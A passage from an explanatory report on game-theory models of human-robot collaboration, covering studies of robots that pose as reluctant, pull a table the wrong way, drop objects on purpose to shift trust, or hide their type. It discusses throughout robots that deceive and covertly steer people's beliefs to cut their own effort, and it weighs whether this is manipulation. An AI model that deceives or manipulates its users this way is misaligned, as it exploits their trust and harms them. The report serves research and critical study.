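$$(p^H)^2 + (v^H)^2 + \theta_i\,\Delta\sum_t (u_i^t)^2,$$

where H marks the end of the task. Missing the target therefore matters only at the end, while effort adds up throughout.

The human's effort cost averages 1 and the robot's averages 5. But the human's estimate of the robot's cost starts between 0.05 and 0.15, so at first the human thinks pushing is about fifty times easier for the robot than it is. In the one-push example, each agent's push was inversely proportional to its effort cost. By that rule, a human with a cost of 1 who thinks the robot's cost is 0.1 expects it to push ten times as hard as they do, while a robot with a cost of 5 would push only a fifth as hard.

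After each push, the human compares the robot's force with the force a conservative robot would have used if the estimate were right. They then adjust the estimate $\hat\theta_r$ to shrink the gap:

$$\hat\theta_r^{\,t+1} = \hat\theta_r^{\,t} - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\big|u_r^{N}(\theta,\theta_h)-u_r^t\big|.$$

The simulations used learning rates η of 0, 2.5, 5, 10 and 20, and at 0 the human never learns. The published formula has a plus sign before η, which would widen the gap.

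The conservative and optimistic robots always pushed the table towards the goal. The robot that modelled the human as trusting first pulled it away from the goal, and the human took over. In the example Losey and Sadigh plot, with a learning rate of 5, this robot used more force in total than the other two but left the table closest to the goal. Its cost was lower than theirs at every learning rate, and the human's cost was lower too. This robot spent a smaller share of its effort pulling the table away from the goal when the human learned faster.

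The learning rule suggests two reasons for the robot to pull the table away from the goal, even though a feeble push would also look reluctant. First, a feeble push raises the human's estimate of the robot's effort cost only until the estimate is high enough to explain the push. No finite effort cost can explain a pull, because a conservative robot would always push at least slightly towards the goal, so pulling keeps raising the estimate. Second, pulling moves the table further from the goal, where the human expects larger forces and makes larger corrections to the estimate.

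This depends on the human learning by small adjustments. A human who applied Bayes' rule and believed that every robot was conservative would assign zero probability to a pull, however heavily the robot's objective penalized effort. If the robot then pulled, Bayes' rule would not determine what the human should believe next. A person might conclude that the robot is very reluctant, or equally that it is broken or has a hidden aim.

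### Why both agents gain

When the plate-carrying robot exaggerates its effort cost, a trusting human overestimates that cost and does work the robot could have done more easily. In the table simulation, the human's initial estimate is far too low, so the robot's influence moves it toward the true value.

The next table, an original calculation, uses the one-push example to show how much this matters. A type 1 human works with a type 5 robot, which knows what the human believes and chooses its best push given that belief.

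| Human's estimate of the robot's effort cost | Human's push | Robot's push | Robot's cost | Human's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.153 | 0.700 | 0.590 |
| 5 (the truth) | 0.455 | 0.091 | 0.248 | 0.413 |
| Too high for the robot to push at all | 0.500 | 0.083 | 0.208 | 0.424 |

With an estimate of 0.1, the human leaves the job to a robot that isn't going to do it, and the unfinished work raises both agents' costs. Learning the truth lowers both costs. If the human overcorrects and expects no help, their cost is 0.011 higher than if they knew the truth, which is small compared with what they gained by dropping the original mistake. But when the robot is type 1 and the human already knows it, switching to expecting no help raises the human's cost from 0.222 to 0.313.

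So the finding that both agents gain depends on the starting beliefs. Losey and Sadigh set the human's estimate too low in every trial because they wanted to study humans who expect too much of the robot. They report no trials in which the human started with an estimate that was correct or too high. In such trials the human would probably have lost, as the human does in the plates example.

The simulation also has no fully rational human. It compares robots with conservative, optimistic and trusting models, and Losey and Sadigh did not compute the Bayesian equilibrium for the table. Their evidence that a rational human is harder to exploit than a trusting one therefore comes from the two-step plate example, and even there the two humans behave identically under the uniform prior. A rational human at the table would know that robots may pull to look reluctant. It is unclear whether the human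 would then ignore the pull, or whether the robot would still pull if the human did.

### When the human doesn't respond as planned

Losey and Sadigh also simulated humans who didn't fit the trusting model. One kept the initial estimate throughout. Another expected the robot to repeat its latest force over the next several steps and responded to that. The robot still assumed it was facing a learner with a learning rate of 5, 10 or 20.

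In these conditions, it could do worse than the conservative and optimistic robots. Its pulls used up effort and moved the table the wrong way without teaching the human anything. The damage was smaller when the robot assumed the human learned quickly, because it then planned to pull less. Losey and Sadigh recommend that a robot unsure of the human's trust start by assuming a high learning rate.

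In the plates example, suppose the robot brings one plate and then stands aside, as it would for a trusting human, but the human leaves the rest to the robot. The table ends up with one plate, so the robot gets 0.8 and the human gets 1. If the robot had carried two plates each time, the robot would have got 2.4 and the human 4. If the robot is optimistic and the human expects it to carry, neither brings anything and both get 0. These figures are original calculations.

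The robot can't protect itself by carrying in the second step just in case, because it would incur the unlimited penalty if the human carried too. Let q be the probability that the human takes over after seeing one plate. Posing is then worth

$$2.8\,q + 0.8\,(1-q) = 0.8 + 2q$$

to the robot, which beats the conservative 2.4 only if q is above 0.8. The robot stands to gain 0.4 and to lose 1.6. The human loses either way, by 2 points if the pose works and by 3 if it fails.

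### Ten people and a pendulum

Losey and Sadigh tested the idea on ten volunteers aged 18 to 29. Each used a keyboard to balance a pendulum on a simulated cart by moving the cart, while a virtual robot also applied forces to it. The robot's objective was to keep the pendulum upright and to get the person involved. Each person did five trials with each of two robot strategies, and half the volunteers started with each one.

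Losey and Sadigh wrote both strategies as rules instead of deriving them by solving a game. The conservative robot's rule was to always push against the pendulum's lean. The other strategy, which they describe as inspired by the trusting model, reversed the sign of that rule at the start of the task, so the robot tipped the pendulum further over.

People were active for a larger share of the time with the second robot (t(9) = 4.8, p < .001), which was the robot's objective, but the pendulum stayed upright for less of the time (t(9) = 3.1, p < .05). A falling pendulum also gives people more to do, whatever they think of the robot. A third condition with random disturbances might have separated the effect of the robot's apparent objective from that of a harder task.

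The questionnaire gives more direct evidence about beliefs. On a seven-point scale, people rated their understanding of the two robots about equally, at 5.45 for the conservative robot and 5.05 for the other. They gave the other robot a much lower rating for sharing their goal of keeping the pendulum upright, at 3.45 against 5.60 for the conservative one. They also reported adapting more to the other robot. The statistical tests treat two answers from each person as independent, which makes the evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

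Losey and Sadigh conclude that the robot misled people about its objective. That seems right about the pendulum, which the robot was in fact trying to keep upright. But one of the two questions used to score this asked whether the robot's objective differed from the participant's. It did differ, because the robot was also trying to make the participant work. People who noticed this misjudged the robot less than the score suggests.

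### Does the influence last?

Five trials with each robot are too few to show whether people eventually see through it. In *Towards Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Mun and colleagues (2022) ran longer tests of a different kind of influence. Their simulated self-driving car planned each encounter as a Stackelberg game, in which one agent commits to a move and the other responds. The car's objective was to slow the human driver without a collision, so it would pull into the driver's lane, predicting that the driver would yield.

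Ten people used a steering wheel and pedals to drive alongside the car, and 45 others took part online by choosing whether to yield or pass. Everyone had 36 encounters across a highway, an intersection and a roundabout. The car's influence faded over these encounters, and by the last one online participants were passing it more often, except at the roundabout, where they had rarely yielded from the start. The drivers were also getting further along the road. They had practised without the car until they reached expert scores, so general improvement at driving is unlikely to explain their progress.

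Sagheb and colleagues then gave a drone a bonus for keeping people unsure whether it cared about avoiding collisions. In practice, it switched at random between backing off early and backing off only when a person was close. Eleven people crossed paths with this drone 25 times and with one that planned each crossing as a Stackelberg game 25 times. The unpredictable drone spent less time backing away. People seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable one, but that trend was not statistically significant.

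This drone influences people by stopping them from learning the true objective, much as types do when they pool, whereas the robot that pulls the table makes people believe in a false one.

In a 2025 follow-up, Sagheb and colleagues tested the car that keeps estimating how a person's strategy is changing. Twenty people each drove 60 times alongside this car, 60 times alongside the original Stackelberg car, and 60 times alongside a version with random noise added to its movements. The last two lost their influence over time, so adding noise was not enough to preserve it. The adaptive car was still slowing people down at the end, and people found it the hardest of the three to predict.

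The drivers earned points for progress along the road, and the car's lasting influence reduced that progress. They also lost points for collisions, so they benefited at the intersection, where the adaptive car had fewer collisions than either alternative.

None of these robots tried to look reluctant or incapable, so the studies don't directly test the trusting model. But they show that people can learn to get around a robot that influences them the same way every time. A person who has carried plates for the same robot for a month has had many chances to notice that it sometimes carries two.

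### Is it manipulation?

One objection is that the robot is manipulating people, a problem evident in the title of *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, feelings or decisions to serve an objective the user can't see. By that definition, the robots with the plates and the table both manipulate the human.

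*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) breaks the question into four parts: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether it causes harm. The incentive can exist even if the designer has no bad motives. A system's reward often depends on what people do, so if it can influence them with little effort, it will often have an incentive to. The plate robot, for example, can get the human to carry two plates for it by leaving only one behind.

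Intent is harder to identify in a program, but the robot's behavior seems close to intentional in the relevant sense. It brings a single plate because it predicts what the human will conclude, and it would bring two if its designers removed the human's belief from the planning state. The influence is also covert, since the pretense depends on the human taking the single plate at face value.

The robot harms the human in the plates example, where the human's reward falls from 4 to 2, but helps them in the table example, where their cost falls. A definition that requires harm would therefore not apply to the second robot. This is not very reassuring, because both robots plan in the same way and the second just happened to meet a human whose mistake was worth correcting.

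Losey and Sadigh reply that such behaviour can be useful because robots often help too much, particularly in rehabilitation. In *Robotic Technologies for Hand Recovery After Stroke*, Reinkensmeyer (2026) confirms that patients "slack" when a robot guides them, slowly and automatically reducing their effort when their movement errors are small. He knows of only two clinical trials in which robotic therapy did significantly worse than the alternative. In one, the robot moved the patients' wrists for them, and in the other, an early walking robot did not actively address slacking. *A structural causal model for robot-assisted upper-limb neurorehabilitation* cites an analysis in which patients who slacked more recovered less.

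This is a good reason to make patients work, but a weaker reason to mislead them. If slacking is an automatic response to small errors, a robot can counter it by allowing larger errors, whatever the patient believes about its objective. Reinkensmeyer also discusses constraint-induced movement therapy, in which patients wear a mitt on their good hand so that they have to use the impaired one. In a large trial published in 2006, patients wore the mitt for 90% of their waking hours. The therapy substantially improved their recovery, and nobody had to deceive them about the mitt's purpose.

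Engineers are also trying to design controllers that prevent patients from slacking. Many rehabilitation robots help more when the patient's movement is further off target. If the patient eases off, the robot makes up the difference, so the error stays small and the controller has no separate record that the patient is doing less. *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy* (Kim, Moon and Choi, 2026) gives the controller two settings, one for the robot's assistance and one for how strongly the patient's own force affects the movement.

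They tested it by feeding three controllers the same artificial input, in which the user's contribution dropped to 45%. The new controller put the human contribution at 0.282, while the two standard ones put it at 0.595 and 0.535. So the new design registers the drop more clearly instead of compensating for it. The test used no patients, though, and doesn't show that anyone would work harder as a result.

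Covert influence has a precedent in therapy. *Using visual feedback distortion to alter coordinated pinching patterns for robotic rehabilitation* proposes secretly distorting what patients see of their movements to help them break habits they learned when they were more disabled. The aim is the patient's recovery, and a patient could agree in advance to therapy that includes some disguised feedback. Someone setting a table has made no such agreement, and the robot influences them to save its own effort.

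Deception also has a practical drawback if people notice it. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (2025) compared straightforward handovers with ones in which a robot playfully deceived the person. People enjoyed the deceptive handovers more and rated that robot as slightly more competent, but also as less reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent. A robot that poses as weak needs people to believe the pose, so each time someone catches it, the next pose is less likely to work.

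### Planning around trust

So far, trust has meant believing that the robot's actions honestly reflect its objective. Other researchers use the word for confidence in the robot's ability, which they think the robot should estimate and adjust. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) studies a robot that clears three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reaches for an object, a person either lets it continue or steps in and takes the object.

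The team gets 1 point if the robot clears a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. The team loses 4 points if the robot drops the can and 9 if it breaks the glass, but loses nothing if it drops a bottle. When the person steps in, the team gets no points. The robot can't observe the person's trust, so it assigns a probability to each of seven trust levels and updates these probabilities when the person steps in or holds back. Chen and colleagues fitted the model to the choices of 222 online participants.

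They then tested it with 201 people online and 20 in a laboratory, using a robot that never failed. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last, by which time people had seen it succeed. A robot that ignored trust went straight for the glass. The trust-aware robot earned more in both experiments, mainly because people intervened less often. They intervened on the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory.

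That robot earned trust by doing the job well. Chen and colleagues next simulated a robot that breaks the glass nine times in ten, gets only 0.3 points for a bottle and can fail on purpose. It reaches for the can first, to see what the person does. If the person steps in, trust is already low, and the robot doesn't need to lower it. If the person holds back, the robot deliberately fails with the bottles so the person will step in when it reaches for the glass.

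Letting this robot take the glass is worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, while stepping in is worth 0. Failing on purpose with all three bottles loses the robot 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36, compared with −1.65 for a robot that tried to maximize trust. No human participants worked with a robot that failed on purpose.

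As at the simulated table, the human at first expects too much of the robot, and the robot corrects this with a misleading action. The person ends up right about the glass, though possibly wrong about the bottles. The robot has no selfish reason to deceive here, since the two share every point, but the method still relies on the human's trust. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them. Someone who guessed that it was dropping bottles on purpose would learn nothing about its real ability from the drops.

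They chose deliberate failure partly because their robot arm couldn't speak. A robot that can communicate has better options, such as asking for help, which gets the person to step in without a staged failure. In *When To Seek Help* (2024), a robot working under a human supervisor can ask for help. The model, fitted to data from a first experiment, suggests that asking for help with difficult tasks can raise the supervisor's trust. In a second experiment, a policy that took trust into account performed better than one that didn't.

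Designers can also change what the robot is rewarded for. In *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, a simulated robot scouts fifteen sites and advises a person whether to wear protective gear at each. A person who reliably does the opposite of what the robot advises is as useful to it as one who obeys, so the paper proposes giving the robot a bonus each time its advice matches the actual danger. The bonus starts at about 30 points and shrinks to almost nothing by the last site.

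With an accurate robot and a person who really does reverse its advice, the bonus lowers the average score only slightly when trust starts high, from −798 to −801, and raises final trust from 0.60 to 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. When trust starts low, the score falls from −768 to −833, because the robot no longer takes advantage of the person's reliable disobedience. The bonus also fails at the last site, where the robot has no future trust to gain and goes back to giving a distrustful person the wrong advice.

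In the same simulations, the robot also scores lower when its model of the human is wrong. If trust starts low and the person ignores the robot's advice instead of reversing it, the manipulative robot, which has the wrong model, scores −809, while a robot with the right model scores −711. The bonus raises the score of the robot with the wrong model to −763, recovering almost half of the difference.

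A similar bonus could stop the robot from posing with the plates. In a calculation made for this report, a robot with effort cost θ gains (4T − 1)θ − 1 by posing in a task with T steps, if one modest step is enough to persuade the human. When θ is 0.2 and the task has two steps, the gain is 0.4, so any bonus above 0.4 for an honest first step would stop the posing. With ten steps the gain is 6.8, and a bonus set for the two-step task would be too small.

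## When should a robot reveal its type, and when should it hide it?

The robots that posed as weak had rewards that differed from the person's. If both agents get exactly the same reward, and the person draws correct conclusions from what they see, the robot can't gain by creating a false belief. The robot that dropped bottles on purpose did share its partner's reward, but its partner's trust was mistaken to begin with. Even when rewards are identical and the person reasons correctly, the robot may still do better by not revealing its type, because revealing it can take time or effort that the task needs.

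Types pool when they act alike, so a human who sees the action learns nothing about which type it came from. They separate when they act differently. Suppose a revealing action loses c points compared with the best uninformative one, and the human understands it with probability q. Suppose also that an informed human gains the team g points at every later step. In a task with T steps, it is worth separating at the start if

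$$q\,g\,(T-1) > c.$$

The plate robot made a similar trade when it pretended to be weak. When the robot and the human share a reward, the only useful thing the robot can signal is its true type, and if the task is short and the human learns slowly, the benefit may not justify what the robot gives up to signal it.

### A capable robot or a confused one

In *Should Collaborative Robots be Transparent?*, Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey study this trade-off with a robot that has two types. A capable robot can reach for any block on a table, while a confused one can reach for only some of them. The robot knows its type and the human doesn't, so the uncertainty is one-sided. VT Collab, the researchers' lab at Virginia Tech, publishes example code for the paper.

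Their method gives a value to every combination of a physical state s and a belief b:

$$V(s,b)=r(s)+\max_{a_h,\,a_{r,1},\dots,a_{r,N}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{N} b(\theta_i)\,V\big(F(s,b,a_h,a_{r,i})\big).$$

Here $r$ is the shared reward, $a_h$ is the human's action, and $a_{r,i}$ is the action the robot takes if it is type $i$. The function $F$ gives the next physical state and the human's next belief. The maximization is over one action for the human and one for each robot type, because the human has to allow for every type. A computer can solve the equation backwards from the last step, on a grid of states and beliefs.

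The maximizing actions form a Bayesian equilibrium at that state and belief, because if the human or any robot type could do better by switching alone, the sum would not be at its maximum. But a game with shared rewards can also have worse equilibria, so the method also assumes the pair finds the best one.

The recursion is a modified version of Harsanyi-Bellman Ad Hoc Coordination, which Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *A Game-Theoretic Model and Best-Response Learning Method for Ad Hoc Coordination*, designed for a different problem. Their agent has to work with strangers and doesn't know what types they could be. Its designer therefore supplies a list of guesses, each a complete program for how a partner might behave. For one partner j, agent i picks

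$$a_i \in \arg\max_{a_i}\sum_{\theta_j^*}\Pr(\theta_j^*\mid H)\sum_{a_j}\pi_j(H,a_j,\theta_j^*)\,Q(s,a_i,a_j),$$

where H is the history so far, $\theta_j^*$ is a guessed type, and $\pi_j$ is the probability that this type takes action $a_j$. Q is the long-term payoff from the two actions, calculated with the Bellman equation of optimal control.

This is a best response for one agent, which takes its partner's behaviour as an input and so doesn't need to solve for an equilibrium. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy deliberately avoid assuming that a stranger is perfectly rational. Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey replaced the guessed programs with a joint maximization over both agents' actions, which predicts more about the human but requires more assumptions.

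The original method can tolerate poor guesses about its partners' types. In a simulated food-gathering task with three players, it was more than twice as efficient as the alternative algorithms, even though none of its guessed types matched its partners exactly. However, Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, found that the probabilities an agent initially assigns to the types can significantly change its long-term payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead the agent plans.

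### Is it worth one step to find out?

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey's simplest example takes place on a line from 0 to 2. The team gets 1 point for ending at the near block (at 0), 2 points for ending at the far block (at 2), and nothing for ending anywhere else. At each of five steps, the human moves the team by −0.2, 0 or +0.2. A capable robot adds −0.1 or +0.1, but a confused one can add only −0.1.

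The team starts at 0.6, and the human thinks the robot is capable with probability 0.2. If the human knew the robot was capable, both should go right at every step and collect 2 points. If the human knew it was confused, they should go left and collect 1. In the solution Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey report, both types of robot always go left, whatever the human does.

They call this behaviour fully opaque. A robot is rationally opaque if its types act alike as long as the human follows the optimal strategy. Starting from 1.0 with the same belief, the robot is only rationally opaque. Both types go left with a rational human, but if the human moves right, a capable robot turns towards the far block, where the team gets 2 points.

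A simple calculation suggests that the robot should not hide its type in either case if the human learns quickly. Let the human begin at 0.6 by moving right. A capable robot also moves right, which takes the team to 0.9, and a confused one pulls the team back to 0.7. If the human now knows which robot they have, they can still reach the better block for that type:

| Plan from 0.6 | Capable robot | Confused robot | Expected reward |
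|---|---|---|---|
| Both types go left throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human tries right, then responds to the type | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |

The last figure is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 1. The first step to the right loses nothing, so c is zero and even a small chance of a capable robot makes that step worth trying. The same is true for every start between 0.5 and 1.1, including 1.0. From starts a little further right, the team couldn't get back to the near block in time if the robot turned out to be confused.

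The opaque result therefore seems to depend on the human learning slowly, and the beliefs that Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey report are consistent with this. After both types move left from 0.6, the human's belief in the capable type falls to 0. Bayes' rule would leave it at 0.2, because both types acted alike. In the second example, the capable robot turns right and the human's belief ends at 0.4. Bayes' rule would raise it to 1, because a confused robot can't move right.

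Their simulated human instead raises the belief by a fixed amount after a move to the right and lowers it after a move to the left. Suppose this amount is η, and the robot has just revealed itself by moving right from 0.6 to 0.9. The human can still turn back for a certain point. To reach the far block, the team must move right at all four remaining steps, and at each one the recursion weights success by the human's current belief. For values of η near the threshold, the third and fourth beliefs have reached 1, so going on is worth

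$$2\,(0.2+\eta)(0.2+2\eta).$$

This exceeds 1 only if η is above about 0.35. If the human learns more slowly, they would still turn back after the capable robot showed what it can do. Trying right and going left throughout would then each earn 1 point, so hiding would be optimal but not the only optimal plan.

The solution is also not a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because the human's beliefs don't follow from the robot's strategy by Bayes' rule. It is better read as the best plan for a human-robot pair in which the human learns in a particular way.

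Slow learning can make sense if the human suspects that a robot's type could change. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy point out that under the usual form of Bayes' rule, one action that a type would never take rules that type out permanently. Their alternative adds the evidence instead of multiplying it, and gives recent actions more weight. In their simulations, agents using it did significantly better when the partner switched types every 10 to 20 steps. But in the block example the robot's type is fixed, so the human only loses reward by learning slowly.

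### Longer tasks and faster learners

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey then solved the line game for many combinations of starting position and belief, with the human's moves reduced to 0.1. They varied the length of the task from 5 to 15 steps and the learning rate η from 0.1 to 0.9. The robot should be opaque in a smaller share of these combinations when the task is longer or the human learns faster. They found the same pattern in a simulated robot arm with three goals, where goals further from the arm's base were worth more.

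They also tried a human who applies Bayes' rule and one who remembers only the robot's latest action. Opaque behaviour was still optimal from some starting points in short tasks, even with the Bayesian human, and again became rarer as the tasks got longer.

The distances on the line may explain this. A human and a capable robot can now move a combined 0.2 per step, so in five steps they can reach the far block only if they start at 1.0 or beyond. If they start below 1.0, knowing the robot's type doesn't help the human, because even a capable robot can't get the team there. With seven steps, this is true only for starts below 0.6, and with nine, only for starts below 0.2. With eleven, they can reach the far block from any start. Much of the opacity with a Bayesian human may therefore come from starts where the robot's type doesn't affect the choice of block.

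The midpoint is an exception. From 1.0 with five steps left, the team can reach either block if it heads there at once, but it can't try one direction and turn back. If the robot is capable, going right earns 2 points. If it is confused, it cancels the human's first move, which leaves too little time to reach the near block. Going right is therefore worth 2b points on average, where b is the probability that the robot is capable, while going left guarantees 1 point. When b is below one half, both types of robot should go left, even if the human would identify the robot after a single move.

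### Opaque robots and real partners

Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey ran two user studies to test whether people score more with a robot that hides its type. Both studies compared an opaque robot that maximized the team's reward with a transparent one that also earned a bonus for revealing its type. Half of the robots of each kind were capable and half were confused.

In the online study, 30 people shared control of a simulated car with a robot for three steps at a time. They had to pass another car, turn or park. The team's reward was higher overall with opaque robots (t(179) = 2.62, p < .05). The difference was significant for passing and turning but not for parking. People showed no clear preference for either kind of robot (t(179) = 1.06, p = .29). Each person contributed six of the 180 pairs of trials, but the overall test treats the pairs as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it looks.

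The second study had 13 people build towers with a robot arm. Each tower had six blocks, three from each partner. Capable robots could lift any block, while confused robots could lift only the small ones. The team gained 0.5 points when both picked the same block, lost 0.5 when they picked different blocks, and gained another 0.1 for each tall block.

People correctly identified the transparent robot's type 75% of the time, but the opaque robot's only 48% of the time, which is about chance. They still earned more with the opaque robot (p < .001), and again showed no clear preference (t(51) = 0.48, p = .63). Their scores did not change significantly between the first four towers and the last four.

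The scoring explains why the pair does better here when the robot hides its type. Leaving colour aside, a pair that always uses small blocks scores 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 with either type of robot. To find out the type, the human could start with a tall block. A capable robot would match it, scoring 0.7, and a confused one would be unable to, scoring −0.4, for an average of 0.15. If the human then knows the type, each later turn averages 0.6, so three turns give 0.15 + 2 × 0.6 = 1.35. By this report's own calculation, learning the type would be worthwhile only with five or more turns, or towers of at least ten blocks.

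Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey suggest that the opaque robot was also easier to coordinate with because it chose the same block whatever its type. This resembles the fetch game, where a robot that always went was more useful than one that responded to its private cost. Participants who worked with the transparent robot often knew more about it but may have found its next move harder to predict.

The studies support the model's ranking of these robots in short tasks, but the comparison is narrow because Sagheb, Gandhi and Losey picked tasks in which the robot hides its type under their method, and they gave the transparent robot a bonus that was not part of the team's score. A transparent robot that revealed its type only when this raised the team's expected score would have been a stronger competitor, although in tasks this short it might have acted just like the opaque one.

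### Failing early to teach

When a person and robot repeat a task, a demonstration can be worthwhile even if it hurts performance at first. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis and colleagues have a robot and a person clear two bottles and two cups from a table over three rounds. The robot can't lift the farther bottle when the bottle is full of water. It also doesn't know where one of the bins is, so it may knock another bin off the table. The person could prevent both problems by emptying the bottle and moving a bin, but at first doesn't know about them.

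The team gets a point for every object that ends up in a bin. The robot knows the full payoff table and chooses first in each round:

| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves a bin | Person also empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the closer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In the model, each time a person sees the robot take an action and sees the result, they have probability α of learning the right response to that action, until they learn it. They learn only about the action they saw, so watching the robot fail with one bottle doesn't teach them about the other.

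Nikolaidis and colleagues set α to 0.9. The expected totals below, an original calculation, show how the number of rounds changes the best lesson:

| Robot's action in every round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Stay idle | 4 | 6 |
| Pick up the closer bottle | 3.8 | 6.78 |
| Pick up both bottles | 3.6 | 7.56 |

With two rounds, the robot should let the person clear the cups. With three, it should try for both bottles and fail, because enough time remains to benefit from what the person learns from the failure. If α were below about 0.63, staying idle would be best even with three rounds.

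The robot should also teach early. Nikolaidis and colleagues prove that if the robot can see whether the person has learned, it should keep repeating the best action the person has already learned, even if another action might eventually earn more reward. Any other action worth teaching now would have been more worth teaching earlier, when more rounds remained to use it. The robot can therefore compute its best plan quickly. If it has to infer what the person knows, it must track three possibilities for each of its m actions, or $3^m$ combinations.

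A study with 60 people compared the model with a robot that assumed anyone who learned anything from one failure would learn the whole payoff table. That robot therefore started with the closer bottle, where failure reduced the payoff less, and then went for both. When it could not directly observe what people had learned, six of the ten people who worked with it still hadn't realized after the first round that it couldn't lift the full bottle.

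The robot with the more modest model of learning earned 42% more than the other robot when it had to infer what people knew, and 52% more when the experimenter asked people after each round and told the robot their answers. The effect of the learning model was significant (F(1,56) = 18.58, p < .001). When the higher-earning robot had to infer what people knew, 73% of the people who worked with it responded correctly in the second round, below the assumed 90%, and all of them did by the third.

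This robot fails on purpose, but it really can't lift the full bottle, whereas the other robot pretended by dropping bottles it could have carried. A person who believes what they see therefore learns something true about what this robot can do.

### When the partner wants something else

With different objectives, the better-informed agent may prefer its partner to believe something other than the truth. Li, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2024), in *Intent Demonstration in General-Sum Dynamic Games via Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations*, study an agent whose objective is private and one or more partners who are trying to learn it. The agent's cost at each step is

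$$\rho_1 \times \text{task cost} + \rho_2 \times \text{error in the partners' estimates}.$$

A designer who wants the agent to be understood makes $\rho_2$ larger. If $\rho_2$ is zero, the agent influences beliefs only when this lowers its own task cost.

Like Losey and Sadigh's trusting human, the partners play the Nash equilibrium for their current estimate of the agent's objective and correct that estimate as they watch the agent. The agent includes their estimates in the state when it plans. If the dynamics are linear and the costs are quadratic, the agent's planning problem is a standard one in optimal control.

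Li and colleagues prove two results for such games. First, an agent can shrink the error in its partners' estimates of its objective by at least a fixed proportion at every step, provided that its expected action always depends on its objective in a way the partners can recover and that they learn at a suitable rate. Second, an agent with $\rho_2$ set to zero, whose partners start with a correct estimate, can under mild conditions achieve a strictly lower cost than if its objective were common knowledge throughout.

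The second result holds because the agent could always play its usual Nash strategy. Its partners would then see what they expected, keep their correct estimate, and produce the ordinary equilibrium. The agent therefore can't do worse than in that equilibrium, and it can do better if a slightly different action would shift their estimate in its favor. The guarantee covers only the agent's own cost, and its partners may be worse off for being misled.

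In one test, two robot arms had to lift a pot by opposite handles, and only the left arm had information about which handle it would take. With a positive $\rho_2$, the left arm exaggerated its movement towards that handle, and the right arm's estimate reached the true value sooner than when the left arm did not account for its partner's learning.

In a simulation of moving furniture with $\rho_2$ set to zero, a human wanted to turn a table to a certain angle, and a robot had to work out which one. The table started at 0.6 radians, while the robot's first guess at the target averaged 0.1. When the human wanted 1.1 radians, they put effort into correcting the robot's belief. When they wanted 0.3, the table was already fairly close, and they let the robot learn more slowly than it would have from a human who wasn't planning around its learning. In both cases, their task cost was lower than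 that of a human who didn't plan this way.

In the second case, the human leaves the robot's mistake uncorrected because correcting it would take more effort than it would save. They have no other reason to keep the robot ignorant. A robot that shares the human's reward can be justified in staying opaque for the same reason, so an observer can't tell from silence alone whether an agent has a conflicting objective.

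### Getting the person to reveal a goal

The robot may also need to learn the human's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) have the robot set up "critical decision points", situations in which different human goals call for different next actions.

To find them, the robot has a set of plausible strategies for each goal. It averages these into a probability for each next action, written $\bar\pi_g(a\mid s,H)$ for goal g, state s and history H. It then adds up how much the goals disagree:

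$$M(s,H)=\sum_{i<j} D\big(\bar\pi_{g_i}(\cdot\mid s,H),\;\bar\pi_{g_j}(\cdot\mid s,H)\big),$$

where D measures the difference between two distributions. If M is above a chosen threshold, the state is a critical decision point. The robot looks several moves ahead, and picks an action that balances progress on the task against the chance of reaching such a state. After the person's next move, it updates its belief with Bayes' rule and plans again.

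Ghose and colleagues tested this in a kitchen where a person and a robot take turns preparing one of 30 dishes, and only the person knows which. Suppose the ingredients so far would suit either a salad or a stew. The robot would be guessing if it put something into the pan, so it finishes gathering what both dishes need and lets the person make the first move that distinguishes them. If the person puts the kale in a bowl, they are probably making a salad.

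In this example, learning and helping barely conflict for the robot because fetching ingredients is useful whatever the dish, so its c in the earlier inequality is close to zero. The robot inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than methods based only on observation, or methods that gathered information with less regard for whether the robot's actions suited the real goal.

The second task was hide-and-seek, with the robot as the seeker. The robot caught the hider sooner by steering towards critical decision points than by exploring at random or running at the hider on sight. The hider would rather keep their goal private, but the robot's model assumes the hider's next move depends only on that goal and the situation. It does not account for a hider who knows what the robot is trying to find out.

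Suppose a hider has two equally likely destinations and reaches a fork, with one destination to the left and the other to the right. Going straight to the destination reveals it. A hider who expects the robot to be watching might start left in both cases, which means a detour half the time. If the robot still treated left as proof of the left-hand destination, it would be wrong half the time. The detour is worthwhile if it hurts the hider less than being found would. An informed robot also has to weigh what it loses by an action against the value of what the other agent comes to believe. If both agents have private goals, each has to make that comparison while also working out what the other is trying to learn.

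## How can the game be solved when both agents are learning?

When both agents have private types and act more than once, nobody has a general method for finding a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Researchers can solve small games exactly, and a game in which both agents get the same reward can be reduced to a single-agent planning problem. For most tasks, roboticists instead have the robot estimate the person's type and then plan as if the estimate were right.

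### Beliefs need strategies, and strategies need beliefs

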